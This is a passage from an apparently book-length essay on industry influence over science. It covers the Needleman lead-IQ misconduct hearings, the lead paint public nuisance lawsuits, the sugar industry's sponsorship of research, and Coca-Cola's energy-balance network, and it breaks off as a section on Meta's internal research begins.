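| 2000–2009 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.5 |

The averages come from only 47 samples, with fewer than 11 in each period before 2020. The area also had two large lead smelters, which closed by the early 1970s, so cleaner petrol was not the only cause of the decline. Even so, a roughly hundredfold fall is hard to reconcile with Kehoe's first premise. When he told the Senate in the 1960s that nobody had ever escaped absorbing lead, nearly all the lead in these people's hair came from sources that regulation and factory closures could remove.

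## Lead and children: the misconduct charges against Herbert Needleman and the paint lawsuits

By the 1970s scientists knew how much lead Americans carried but not whether ordinary amounts harmed children. Herbert Needleman, who later wrote about Kehoe and Patterson, suspected that children with lead levels well below Kehoe's threshold were losing some of their ability to learn. At a Philadelphia clinic, he had met a boy who struggled with words and ideas, and he wondered how many such patients had undiagnosed lead poisoning.

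### Lead in baby teeth

A blood test mostly shows recent exposure, so a child who swallowed lead at two may test normal at seven. Lead stays much longer in bone and teeth, and baby teeth can be collected without a medical procedure once they fall out. In 1972 Needleman reported that 69 baby teeth from inner-city Philadelphia averaged 51 parts per million of lead, compared with 11 in 40 teeth from the suburbs.

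He then moved to Massachusetts and asked first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville for their teeth. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, more than 2,100 children gave at least one. Their teachers, who did not know the lead results, answered eleven questions about each child, such as whether the child was easily distracted or could follow a sequence of directions.

Needleman and his colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979). They compared 58 children with high lead in their teeth to 100 with low lead, none of whom had symptoms of lead poisoning. The high-lead group averaged about 102 on a standard IQ test and the low-lead group about 106.5. The high-lead children also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing, and their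 teachers rated them significantly lower on nine of the eleven questions.

The researchers examined 39 other variables that might explain the gap. They adjusted the scores for five of these on which the groups differed or might differ, including the parents' IQ and the mother's education, and the gap remained.

A loss of four or five IQ points would be hard to notice in one child but would matter more across a population. If IQ averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, about 23 people in every thousand score below 70. Lowering everyone's score by four and a half points would raise that to about 45.

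### Which criticisms were fair

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, raised the main objections. In 1974 she had reported a link between lead and lower IQ in a group of Black preschool children on Long Island. When she followed them into school, she concluded that any effect was minimal, and in 1981 she published that result with a critique of Needleman's study.

She objected to how Needleman chose his subjects. He had left about 100 tested children out of the final comparison. A researcher who sees the scores first could create a false result by dropping a few high-scoring children from the high-lead group and a few low-scoring ones from the low-lead group. Needleman said he had excluded children for reasons he had fixed in advance, such as a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or a home where English was not the only language. He later produced a line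 of computer code that applied these rules in every analysis. The code shows that he followed the rules, but not when he wrote them. Hugh Pitcher, an economist who had analysed the data at the EPA, told Newsweek, in *Lead Lies and Data Tape*, that the researchers selected the children before they knew the children's IQs.

Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, reanalyzed Needleman's data with the excluded children put back in and other variables added. He told Education Week (1992) that Needleman's conclusions still held. Ernhart was right to ask about the exclusions, but they had not produced Needleman's finding.

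Another objection was that Needleman had not adjusted for the children's ages. The IQ test already compares each child with others of the same age, but Ernhart argued that this was not enough. Schwartz added age to the equations and got "essentially the identical results". Ernhart had not adjusted for age in her own 1981 paper.

Critics also pointed out that anyone who runs enough tests will find some differences by chance. That is a sensible warning about any single result in the study, but chance is a weaker explanation for nine out of eleven teachers' ratings going the same way, even allowing that a distractible child will probably score badly on several of them.

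The hardest objection to answer was confounding, in which another factor, such as poverty, accompanies both high lead and low scores. Needleman had measured parents' intelligence with a short vocabulary test and their attitudes with a questionnaire. Both measures are rough, so adjusting for them removes only part of the confounders' effect. The study also tested each child at only one age, so it could not rule out that slower children had swallowed more lead because they put more things in their mouths. Reanalysing data from the same 158 children could not settle this, because it required studies that followed children from birth.

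The EPA examined these questions when it began revising its standard for lead in air in 1982. An expert panel, whose members included the psychologist Sandra Scarr, at first concluded that neither Needleman's study nor Ernhart's could settle whether low levels of lead harmed children. Needleman and the EPA's own analysts then reanalyzed the data as the panel had recommended, and by 1986 the agency had accepted his main findings. The review worked much as scientific criticism should, because the reviewers prompted new analysis and changed their assessment in response.

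### From a lawsuit to a misconduct charge

The charges resurfaced through a pollution lawsuit. In 1990 the US Department of Justice asked Needleman to testify against three companies over lead contamination at Midvale, Utah. The companies hired Ernhart and Scarr, who spent two days in his laboratory examining his printouts. The case settled before trial for $63 million.

In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) says that Ernhart and Scarr then wrote a long document accusing him of unscientific behaviour, and that a lawyer at Hunton & Williams sent it to the misconduct office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded some of his work. Defence lawyers in other lead cases also received copies. Hunton & Williams had represented Ethyl and DuPont in their fight against limits on leaded petrol.

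Ernhart told Education Week that she had received about $60,000 a year for about six years from the lead industry's research body, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization. By Needleman's own account, those grants began after her 1981 critique. This looks more like industrial selection, in which an industry funds researchers whose work already favors its interests, than payment for an opinion.

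NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, to look into the complaint. In December 1991 a preliminary panel found that he had not fabricated, falsified or plagiarised anything. It attributed his selection of children to "a lack of scientific rigor" but called his statistical model questionable and said it could not rule out misrepresentation. The university opened a full investigation.

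The university wanted closed hearings to protect the accused, but Needleman wanted open ones. Almost 400 scientists signed a petition supporting him, the faculty voted unanimously in his favor, and he sued the university and NIH. The university relented and held two days of public hearings in April 1992.

In a lecture the previous October, Scarr had said that she and Ernhart felt the data had been "massaged, to put it mildly". When the chairman asked her at the hearing, Scarr agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charges of misconduct. Ernhart would not say who was paying her lawyer. Newspapers reported that the money came from a trust fund and that neither woman knew who had contributed to it. These exchanges come from Needleman's article. He naturally chose ones that helped him, but he quoted the official transcript.

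In May the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. It also recommended that Needleman correct his published description of the study's procedures and let any interested scholar have the complete data. The federal Office of Research Integrity accepted that outcome in 1994. Its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) summarizes the investigation without naming him, but the details match his case. Federal reviewers found that he had reported his procedures inaccurately and misplotted three points on a graph that supported his hypothesis, but they did not consider this enough to amount to misconduct.

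Each side could quote part of that result. A news item by Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, began by saying that Needleman had "misrepresented his work" and only later mentioned that investigators had cleared him. Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*, a hostile opinion column, attributes harsher phrases to the two investigations, including "deliberate misrepresentation" and "substandard science". His supporters tended to report the acquittal and say little about the corrections. According to an obituary in Valley News, the federal inquiry did not find that any mistakes had influenced his conclusions.

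The process harmed Needleman even though it cleared him. He told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending. He also sued over the procedures, but a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 1994, and the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision in *Herbert L. Needleman v. Harold E. Varmus* (1997).

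### Telling criticism from a weapon

Ernhart and Scarr presented themselves as whistleblowers, and they had found some real faults. Their complaint was also obviously useful to the lead industry's lawyers, so an observer has to judge the criticism separately from how others use it.

The criticism can be judged without knowing who paid for it. Schwartz was right to correct the alleged flaw and see whether the answer changed. If the gap Needleman found had vanished when the excluded children were added back, the study would have been wrong, whatever the lead companies hoped to gain by saying so.

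Needleman had made that check harder than it needed to be. He shared data with scientists he trusted but refused the industry, because he had seen its technicians distort good data. His fear was reasonable, but refusing meant that he decided who counted as a genuine scientist. If the data had been open, the industry could have produced misleading reanalyses, but everyone else could have corrected them.

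Choosing a statistical model is ordinary scientific work, and journals often publish arguments about it. The federal definition of misconduct specifically excluded honest differences in interpreting data. Sending the complaint about Needleman's work to a misconduct office put his career at risk over questions that a reanalysis could answer. It also let defence lawyers tell a jury that the government's witness was under investigation.

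Ernhart's 1981 article looks like normal science, since she published her objections where Needleman could reply. But by 1991 the EPA had considered much the same objections, other researchers had repeated the finding, and a law firm was pursuing the complaint. This doesn't prove that either woman was insincere, but it suggests that the complaint's sponsors cared more about Needleman's credibility than about the effect of lead.

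A later dispute had less scientific content. In 2007 the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, asked the EPA to remove the toxicologist Deborah Rice as chair of a panel reviewing a flame retardant called deca. Needleman (2008), in *The Case of Deborah Rice*, recounts that the Council did not dispute the panel's report. It accused her of bias, partly because she had told Maine's legislature that the chemical was dangerous and that the state should phase it out. A reviewer's public campaigning is a fair thing to raise. But the EPA removed her comments as well as her name, so readers could not judge whether bias had affected them. Needleman was her friend and wrote as an advocate. (Meta's plans concerning a critic, covered in a later section, raise similar questions.)

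### What later studies found

By the time of the hearing, the evidence that lead harmed children no longer depended on Needleman's research. Schwartz told Newsweek that the EPA had stopped using the 1979 study because newer studies had found effects at lower levels.

The most useful new studies measured lead in children's blood repeatedly from infancy and tested the children years later. They also sent observers to assess the home, which helped them account for confounding better. One, led by David Bellinger in Boston, found that each extra 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age two was associated with an IQ 5.8 points lower at age ten. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.7 to 9.9 points, and blood lead at other ages was not significantly linked to IQ, so the study might mislead if taken alone.

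In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled the records of 1,333 children from seven such studies in the United States, Mexico, Yugoslavia and Australia. After adjusting for home environment, the mother's IQ and other factors, they found that IQ fell by roughly seven points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre. More than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms.

| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Approximate loss of IQ points | Loss per microgram |
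|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 to 30 | 1 | 0.1 |

The steep loss at the lowest lead levels is the opposite of what Kehoe's threshold would predict, but confounding is also hardest to exclude there, because the differences between children are small. Kenny Crump and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2013 and found some errors, but largely confirmed the association, including below 10 micrograms.

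The US Centers for Disease Control had already lowered its level of concern from 25 to 10 micrograms per decilitre in 1991. *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (LEAD Action News, 1994) quotes a 1993 National Academy of Sciences report that linked levels around 10 to problems with growth and school achievement.

### What the paint industry knew

As the lead in petrol was reduced, old paint accounted for a larger share of children's exposure to lead. For decades the main white pigment in house paint was white lead, which could make up much of the paint's weight. Old paint breaks down into flakes and dust, which small children put in their mouths.

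Two physicians in Brisbane, A. J. Turner and J. L. Gibson, described lead poisoning in children in 1892, and in 1904 Gibson traced it to painted verandas and railings. Over the following decades, several European countries restricted white lead in indoor paint, mainly to protect painters.

American lead companies formed the Lead Industries Association in 1928. By the early 1930s its staff were discussing reports of children poisoned by painted toys and cribs. The association treated these poisonings as a narrow problem and kept promoting white lead for houses, launching a national campaign in 1939. In 1943 the Boston neurologist Randolph Byers reported that children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were failing at school. Byers wrote in his memoirs, which Needleman cites, that the association responded by threatening him with a million-dollar lawsuit.

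In the 1950s the association increasingly blamed slum housing and parents. Its director of health and safety, Manfred Bowditch, wrote in a 1956 letter that most lead poisoning cases were in Black and Puerto Rican families, and asked how anyone could educate such parents. The letter shows that he knew children were still being poisoned. In 1955 the industry had accepted a voluntary limit of 1% lead in interior paint. The federal government banned lead paint for homes in 1978.

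Historians disagree about how much the companies were to blame. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner argue that the companies sold a product they knew was poisoning children. Peter English, a physician and historian, argues in *Old Paint* (2001) that doctors recognised the scale of the problem only gradually and that the companies' responses were reasonable by the standards of the time. All three have been paid experts in the litigation, Markowitz and Rosner for plaintiffs and English for the industry. English has a point about the market, because makers had largely switched to other pigments for interior paint by mid-century. His argument is less convincing for the 1939 campaign, which came after the association had heard about the poisoned children.

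### Rhode Island and California

Families who sued paint companies usually lost because they could not show whose pigment was on their walls. A house might have ten coats of paint from several makers. Governments therefore tried public nuisance, an old legal claim against anyone who interferes with a right the whole community shares, for example by blocking a road or fouling a river. They argued that lead paint across a whole state or county was one nuisance, so nobody had to trace each coat to its maker.

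Rhode Island sued in 1999. The first trial ended without a verdict, but in February 2006 a second jury found three companies liable: Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and Millennium Holdings. Estimates of the cost of cleaning up the state's homes ran to $2.4 billion.

In July 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict. It accepted that lead paint had gravely harmed children, but held that the trial judge should have dismissed the case at the start. A defendant had to control the source of a nuisance when it did harm, and the companies had lost control of their pigment when they sold it, often more than half a century earlier. The court also held that a child's safety in a private home was not a public right like the use of air or water. It said that claims against manufacturers belonged under product liability law, and that state law already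 made landlords responsible for maintaining their buildings.

Santa Clara County, California, sued in 2000, and nine other cities and counties eventually joined the suit. After a trial without a jury, a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, which had inherited the liabilities of an older paint maker, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing hazards. He cleared DuPont and Atlantic Richfield.

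California's courts could hold a company liable for helping to create the nuisance even if it no longer controlled the paint. The local governments had to prove that each company had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it would harm children, not merely that it had sold a product that later proved dangerous. The courts also accepted that a community has a shared interest in housing that does not poison its children.

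| | Rhode Island | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company control the paint when it does harm? | Yes | No |
| Can danger inside private homes violate a public right? | No | Yes |
| What the companies' old records could prove | Knowledge, which could not make up for the lack of control | Knowledge and promotion, both essential to the claim |
| Outcome | Verdict overturned, 2008 | Settlement of $305 million, 2019 |

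Similar records were therefore almost useless to Rhode Island on appeal but decisive in California. A memo proving that an executive knew about poisoned children in 1935 does not show who controlled a windowsill in 1995, but it is strong evidence that the company's advertisements for interior paint were not an innocent mistake.

In 2017 a California appeals court found too little evidence in the records that the three companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to houses built before 1951. This reduced what the companies owed to about $409 million. They settled in July 2019 for $305 million without admitting liability.

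## Sugar: a paid review, a stopped rat study and a dispute among historians

Lawsuits made most of the tobacco files public, but the best-known sugar papers were found through an internet search. In 2010 Cristin Kearns, a dentist who had become a researcher, learned that the University of Illinois held the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the sugar industry's research body until his death in 1971. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* counts 319 relevant documents, totaling 1,551 pages. Unlike the tobacco record, this collection was not skewed by plaintiffs' lawyers picking out the worst documents, but it contains only what one adviser received and kept.

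Kearns and her colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used these papers and the letters of the Harvard nutritionist D. Mark Hegsted to reconstruct three episodes. The sponsor in each was the Sugar Research Foundation, which the American sugar industry founded in 1943 and reorganised as an international body in 1968.

### The Harvard review

In the early 1960s, scientists suspected two main dietary causes of heart disease. Most leading researchers suspected saturated fat, which raises blood cholesterol. A smaller group, including the British nutritionist John Yudkin, suspected sucrose, or table sugar. The foundation had a stake in both theories. In 1954 its president had told the industry that Americans might eat over a third more sugar if they replaced much of the fat in their diet with carbohydrate.

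In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz describe what the foundation did next. In 1965 it agreed to pay Hegsted and two Harvard colleagues, Robert McGandy and Fredrick Stare, $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money) to review the scientific literature. John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, set the aim of examining papers that had found "some special metabolic peril" in sucrose. He also sent the reviewers articles to include, most of them unfavourable to sugar. Hickson plainly wanted them to answer these articles, though a fair reviewer would have needed to read them anyway. He saw drafts and told Hegsted that the result was what he had in mind.

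The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967. The review did not mention the foundation's funding or role in the work. It concluded that the only dietary changes needed to prevent heart disease were to eat less cholesterol and to replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the kind in most vegetable oils.

Kearns and her co-authors object mainly to how the review reached that conclusion. The Harvard authors looked hard for faults in studies that implicated sugar and were more forgiving of similar studies that implicated fat. For example, a reviewer can reasonably distrust a comparison of sugar consumption between countries, because people in rich countries eat more sugar but also drive and smoke more. The same objection applies to comparisons of butter consumption. The review also judged diets mainly by their effect on cholesterol and gave less weight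 to triglycerides, another fat in the blood, which sugar affects more clearly.

Hickson took some of the evidence against sugar seriously in private. Earlier trials had found that sucrose and starch affected cholesterol differently, but a trial by Hegsted's group had found no difference. Hickson wrote to Hegsted in 1965 to ask whether the volunteers' intake of thiamine, a vitamin that gut bacteria also make, could explain the conflict. He said he had "not been convinced" that anyone had ruled this out. Because Hegsted's result favored sugar, a sponsor interested only in good publicity would have had little reason to question it.

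Kearns and her co-authors say in their 2016 paper that they found no direct evidence that the industry wrote or changed the manuscript. Their case for influence is circumstantial and rests on the payment, the stated aim, the articles, the drafts and the uneven standards.

### The historians' reply

Johns and Oppenheimer argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that this account gets the order of events wrong. In a feeding study paid for by the dairy industry, Hegsted's group had just found that saturated fat from foods such as butter raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect, which dismayed the sponsors. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the sugar industry learned of the findings later and then paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their ideas.

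If that is right, the sugar industry funded the scientists because of the opinion they already held, as in industrial selection. The scientists had also shown that they would publish a result that hurt a sponsor. Hegsted was already a prominent researcher on fat. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* cites his 1965 paper, the source of a formula for predicting how different fats change cholesterol.

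Kearns and her colleagues replied that Hegsted's earlier work had no bearing on whether the review was biased. They wrote in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018) that scientists in the 1960s also had a duty to apply the same criteria to all the evidence. Johns and Oppenheimer answered in the same exchange of letters that reviews of that period normally mixed published findings with the authors' own opinions. Partly to reduce this problem, researchers later developed systematic reviews, which search for and assess studies by fixed rules.

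Kearns is right that the review was uneven, and Johns and Oppenheimer are right that sincere belief could have made it so. Nobody has shown that McGandy, Hegsted and Stare would have judged the evidence differently without the $6,500, but they might not have written the review at all. Hickson chose the subject and wanted an answer to the papers on sugar, so the foundation influenced which argument reached the journal's readers, even if it didn't change what the three scientists believed.

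Neurath (2025), in *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, reports from industry records that the foundation had funded both Stare and Ancel Keys, the best-known advocate of the theory that fat causes heart disease, since 1944. Neurath works for a group that campaigns against fluoride, and some of the early money was for research on tooth decay, so the grants do not show that the industry bought either man's views on heart disease. But they do show that Stare had already received money from the foundation when it commissioned the review.

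Johns and Oppenheimer also warn against judging the authors by modern rules. Food companies commonly paid for nutrition research in the 1960s, including research by supporters of the sugar theory, and journals did not require authors to disclose their funding. This is a good defence against the charge that the authors broke the rules, but a doctor in 1967 still had no way of knowing that the sugar industry had commissioned the article.

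Their case is strongest on the review's consequences. The American Heart Association had told Americans to limit saturated fat before the review appeared in 1967, so the review could not have caused that advice. Large studies, such as the one that followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, also supported the low-fat theory. Walter Willett, a Harvard nutritionist, told The Verge that the later push for low-fat diets came mostly from well-intentioned people who had not paid attention to the data.

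The researchers in San Francisco had made larger claims in public. Glantz said in Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* that the review had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades". In UCSF's *sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016), Kearns said the review had helped shape public and scientific opinion. By 2018 Kearns and colleagues denied ever concluding that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy, and said only that the industry may have had a long history of influence.

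The foundation secretly paid for a review, set its aim and got an uneven treatment of the evidence that suited its interests. But the broader claim that this derailed American nutrition does not hold up, because the advice against fat came first and had other support. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, acknowledges the historians' objection but still treats the payments as a cause of skewed dietary guidelines.

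### Project 259

The Harvard researchers had concluded that animal experiments were of little use for judging whether sugar harms the heart. A year later the foundation paid for an animal experiment to find out why some studies had found that sucrose and starch affected blood fats differently. It suspected that gut bacteria might be responsible.

Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, reconstruct the study from the foundation's reports. W. F. R. Pover, of the University of Birmingham in England, raised rats in sealed isolators so that they had no gut bacteria. He planned to feed these germ-free rats a high-sugar diet and measure their triglycerides, then expose them to bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides rose only after the exposure, the bacteria were probably involved.

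The foundation gave Pover $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970. Equipment arrived late, so he spent the first year on preliminary work. In August 1970 he reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on the sugar diet. Their levels did not overlap with those of rats on ordinary feed, which was made from cereals, soybeans and fish meal. He had not yet tested the starch diet or exposed the germ-free rats to bacteria. He needed about 18 more weeks to finish, but his funding would run out 12 weeks before then.

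On 10 September Hickson gave industry executives his assessment of the foundation's projects and rated the value of Pover's as "nil". The foundation did not extend the grant. At the project's average rate of spending, the 12 unfunded weeks would have cost about $3,000. Pover hoped to find money elsewhere, but Kearns and her co-authors could find no published results.

The interim result, a fall in triglycerides, was potentially bad news for sugar because it suggested that ordinary rats, which do have gut bacteria, would show a rise. The foundation itself read the results this way. In a 1974 report, it described a significant increase in triglycerides in ordinary rats fed sucrose and suggested that gut bacteria were turning the sugar into fat.

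In another awkward finding from the preliminary work, the urine of rats fed sucrose contained less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on ordinary feed. Other scientists had found high levels of this enzyme in people with bladder cancer. The title of the 2017 paper refers to studies "linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia and cancer", but the link to cancer is weak because Pover had measured an enzyme inhibitor, not tumours, and the foundation's summary gives no figures.

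Even a weak link to cancer could have worried the industry. Under a 1958 law, regulators could remove a food from the government's list of safe ingredients if there was evidence that it caused cancer in animals. In October 1969 they removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats developed bladder tumours.

Kearns and colleagues infer that the foundation stopped paying because it disliked where the study was heading, but no surviving document gives that reason. The foundation had a motive, and stopping the nearly finished experiment saved it only $3,000. The Sugar Association, the industry's American trade body, said in 2017 that the project was late and over budget and had overlapped with the foundation's reorganisation. The delay and the reorganisation appear in the foundation's own records. Hickson's "nil" could mean that the result was unwelcome or of no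 practical use to a sugar company.

This may therefore be a case of suppression, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that Philip Morris suppressed Victor DeNoble's rat research. Nobody has found evidence that the foundation forbade Pover to publish or to look for another funder. But when the foundation let his grant lapse, it knew he had not found another funder, and it apparently never published the results itself.

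### The National Caries Program

The sugar industry could not plausibly deny that sugar rots teeth. Its research foundation acknowledged the evidence in its annual report for 1950 and described the aim of its dental research as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". According to Neurath, the industry had been looking for such a method since at least 1930, when it began paying a chemist named Gerald Cox to study tooth decay in rats. In 1939 Cox became the first person to propose publicly that towns add fluoride to their water.

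In the late 1960s the US government planned a large programme to eradicate tooth decay (caries) within ten years. The National Institute of Dental Research, which led the programme, considered using fluoride, making mouth bacteria less harmful, and changing what people ate. Robert Stephan, one of its scientists, was developing an animal test to rank foods by how much decay they caused. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* argues that this test particularly threatened the sugar industry, because sugary foods would probably have ranked near the top.

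The foundation was already backing alternatives. It contributed $12,000 to a project at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, funded mostly by chocolate and confectionery companies. The researchers used monkeys to work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on dextranase, an enzyme meant to break up the sticky film that bacteria make from sugar. A newspaper reported that people might one day sprinkle the enzyme on desserts. The project was distraction research if its purpose was to keep attention off sugar, though a working vaccine would have been a benefit.

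The foundation also got close to the officials planning the programme. In 1968 it appointed Philip Ross, a former manager of research grants at the institute, as president and moved its headquarters near the National Institutes of Health. In October 1969, the month the government's steering committee met to choose research priorities, Ross held a panel meeting on the same subject. Eight of the committee's nine members sat on his panel. The exception was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped to single out sucrose as especially harmful to teeth.

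Even this friendly panel recommended studying which carbohydrate foods cause decay. The foundation omitted that recommendation from its list of the panel's main approaches and from its report to the government. It also promoted dextranase and the vaccine, although Neil Jenkins, a dental scientist it had invited to speak that June, had been sceptical of both.

In 1971 the institute invited researchers to apply for contracts. Kearns and her co-authors compared the institute's description of the research priorities with the foundation's report line by line and found that the institute had incorporated 78% of the report. This material made up a smaller share of the government's plan. Of the plan's 274 lines, 110, or 40%, closely followed the report, and only about a third of those copied it word for word. That is still a remarkable amount for a government body to take from an interested party.

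The 1971 priorities did not include food testing. At a government conference in March 1970, scientists had disagreed about which test was best, but nobody had argued against developing one.

It is harder to show that the industry caused the omission. In September 1969, before the foundation's panel met or its report was submitted, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, told an industry symposium that cutting out sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". Officials may have reached this view on their own, and it had some basis, since it is difficult to persuade children to give up sweets. But the foundation had been courting the institute for more than a year by then, so its influence cannot be ruled out. Kearns and her co-authors could not interview the people involved, and they acknowledge that the industry papers give only a narrow view.

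The programme had mixed results, but its agenda, which suited the industry, helped many children. Dextranase mouth rinses and phosphates added to food failed in people. Fluoride applied to the teeth and protective sealants worked best, and the foundation had recommended both. A 1980 survey found that decay in children had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s, though 64% of children still had it.

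Neglecting this question also hindered regulation. Basil Bibby, who served on both panels, recalled in 1990 that the institute had funded only "one or two small research grants" on how foods cause decay. The institute did not begin work on a standard animal test until 1977. The next year, the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children. The proposal failed mainly because of industry lobbying, but also because regulators had no agreed test for deciding which foods it should cover.

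This episode is the best evidence of agenda-setting among the three, because the foundation's words appear in the government's plan and we can identify the missing research. Nobody needed to hide results, since the experiments that might have harmed the industry had hardly begun.

### Coca-Cola and energy balance

Coca-Cola's more recent research funding is easier to interpret because some of its employees' emails are public. In August 2015 the *New York Times* revealed that the company had spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists. The network presented obesity as an imbalance between the calories people eat and those they burn. This account is true but incomplete, and it let the network emphasise exercise and say little about sugary drinks.

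In July 2014 Rhona Applebaum, a Coca-Cola executive, emailed the proposal for the network to several academics. The campaign group US Right to Know later obtained it through a freedom of information request, and *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analysed it. The proposal described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" and called the science of energy balance a weapon in it. The network was to counter calls for taxes and bans by offering other solutions, and to act as an "honest broker" that journalists would consult on any question about obesity.

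That March, Applebaum had written to two of the academics that the company needed to be "hands-off" as the network got going. Given the plan for something "akin to a political campaign", this looks more like concern for appearances than a sincere wish to leave scientists alone. The network closed at the end of 2015, and the University of Colorado returned $1 million to the company.

In these emails, the sponsor itself explains what it wanted the science to do. Kearns has no such explanation for the Harvard review. The emails do not show that the scientists were insincere. Steven Blair, an exercise researcher who helped found the network, received about $5.4 million from the company for research on energy balance, according to *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*. He had studied the benefits of exercise for decades, and exercise is good for people whether or not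 it offsets the effects of soft drinks.

Some of the research Coca-Cola funded had better safeguards. The company paid for a large international study of childhood obesity between 2011 and 2014. The study's investigators state in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)* that Coca-Cola required only that the study be global and had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. They also set up an outside board to check their work.

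Coca-Cola could still help decide who heard about the study. *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* quotes an email from the chairman of a 2014 conference, who had agreed with Applebaum on a 90-minute session about the study "as part of our sponsorship agreement". The research may have been sound, but the company had paid to give it a prominent audience.

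### Reviews of sweetened drinks

Doctors and officials who lack time to read every study of sugary drinks rely on systematic reviews. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (2013), Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues gathered 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and for children, so they counted 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews' authors, and a third recorded whether those authors had declared a financial link to the food industry.

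| Declared link to the food industry | Conclusions | Did not find that the drinks cause weight gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No | 12 | 2 (17%) |

Reviews with declared links were five times as likely not to find an association (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34). With so few reviews, reclassifying one or two would change the ratio substantially. Most of the five concluded that the evidence was inconclusive rather than that the drinks were harmless, which, as with tobacco, was enough to support a case for delaying action.

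The one review with a declared link that did find an association had support from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. Water competes with soft drinks, so this sponsor may have had an interest in finding one. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found a similar pattern in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. Three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsorship, and all four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. If industries simply funded cautious scientists, the reviews' conclusions would probably not depend on what the sponsor sells.

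Readers can allow for industry links if they know about them. In December 2016 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a review, partly funded by the food industry, which argued that official advice to eat less sugar rested on poor evidence. Krisch's *Industry-Funded Sugar Study* reports that the journal ran it beside an editorial that disputed the conclusion and pointed out the authors' ties to a group funded by Coca-Cola and other companies. Readers of the 1967 Harvard review had no such disclosure or rebuttal.

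### The food industry in court

Lawyers have begun to apply the tobacco comparison to processed food. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which a young Pennsylvania man blamed ultra-processed food for his diabetes and liver disease, because he had not tied his illness to particular products. That December San Francisco sued several large manufacturers, including Coca-Cola and Kraft Heinz. The city likens them to tobacco companies, but Florko (2025) argues in *The Big-Tobacco Playbook Comes for Your Oreos* that junk food is much harder to deal with than cigarettes.

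The comparison with tobacco rests partly on ownership, since Philip Morris once owned Kraft General Foods and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. Schmidt, one of Kearns's co-authors, told NPR in *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* that company records show the tobacco firms deliberately applied their research on additives to food.

San Francisco relies partly on public nuisance law, as California's local governments did against the makers of lead paint, so what the food companies knew may matter again. Discovery could therefore give historians the companies' own files on what their research found, which historians of the food industry have mostly lacked.

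## Meta: lawyers, internal studies of teenagers and the court record to 2026

Lawsuits have already made public some of the internal research of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Hundreds of families and school districts are suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people's mental health, and dozens of states are suing Meta. Since 2022 a federal court in northern California has handled many of these claims together. The released documents include surveys, chat messages and meeting notes. Some were only about three years old when the public saw them, whereas many of the tobacco papers were decades old.

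### What only the platform can measure

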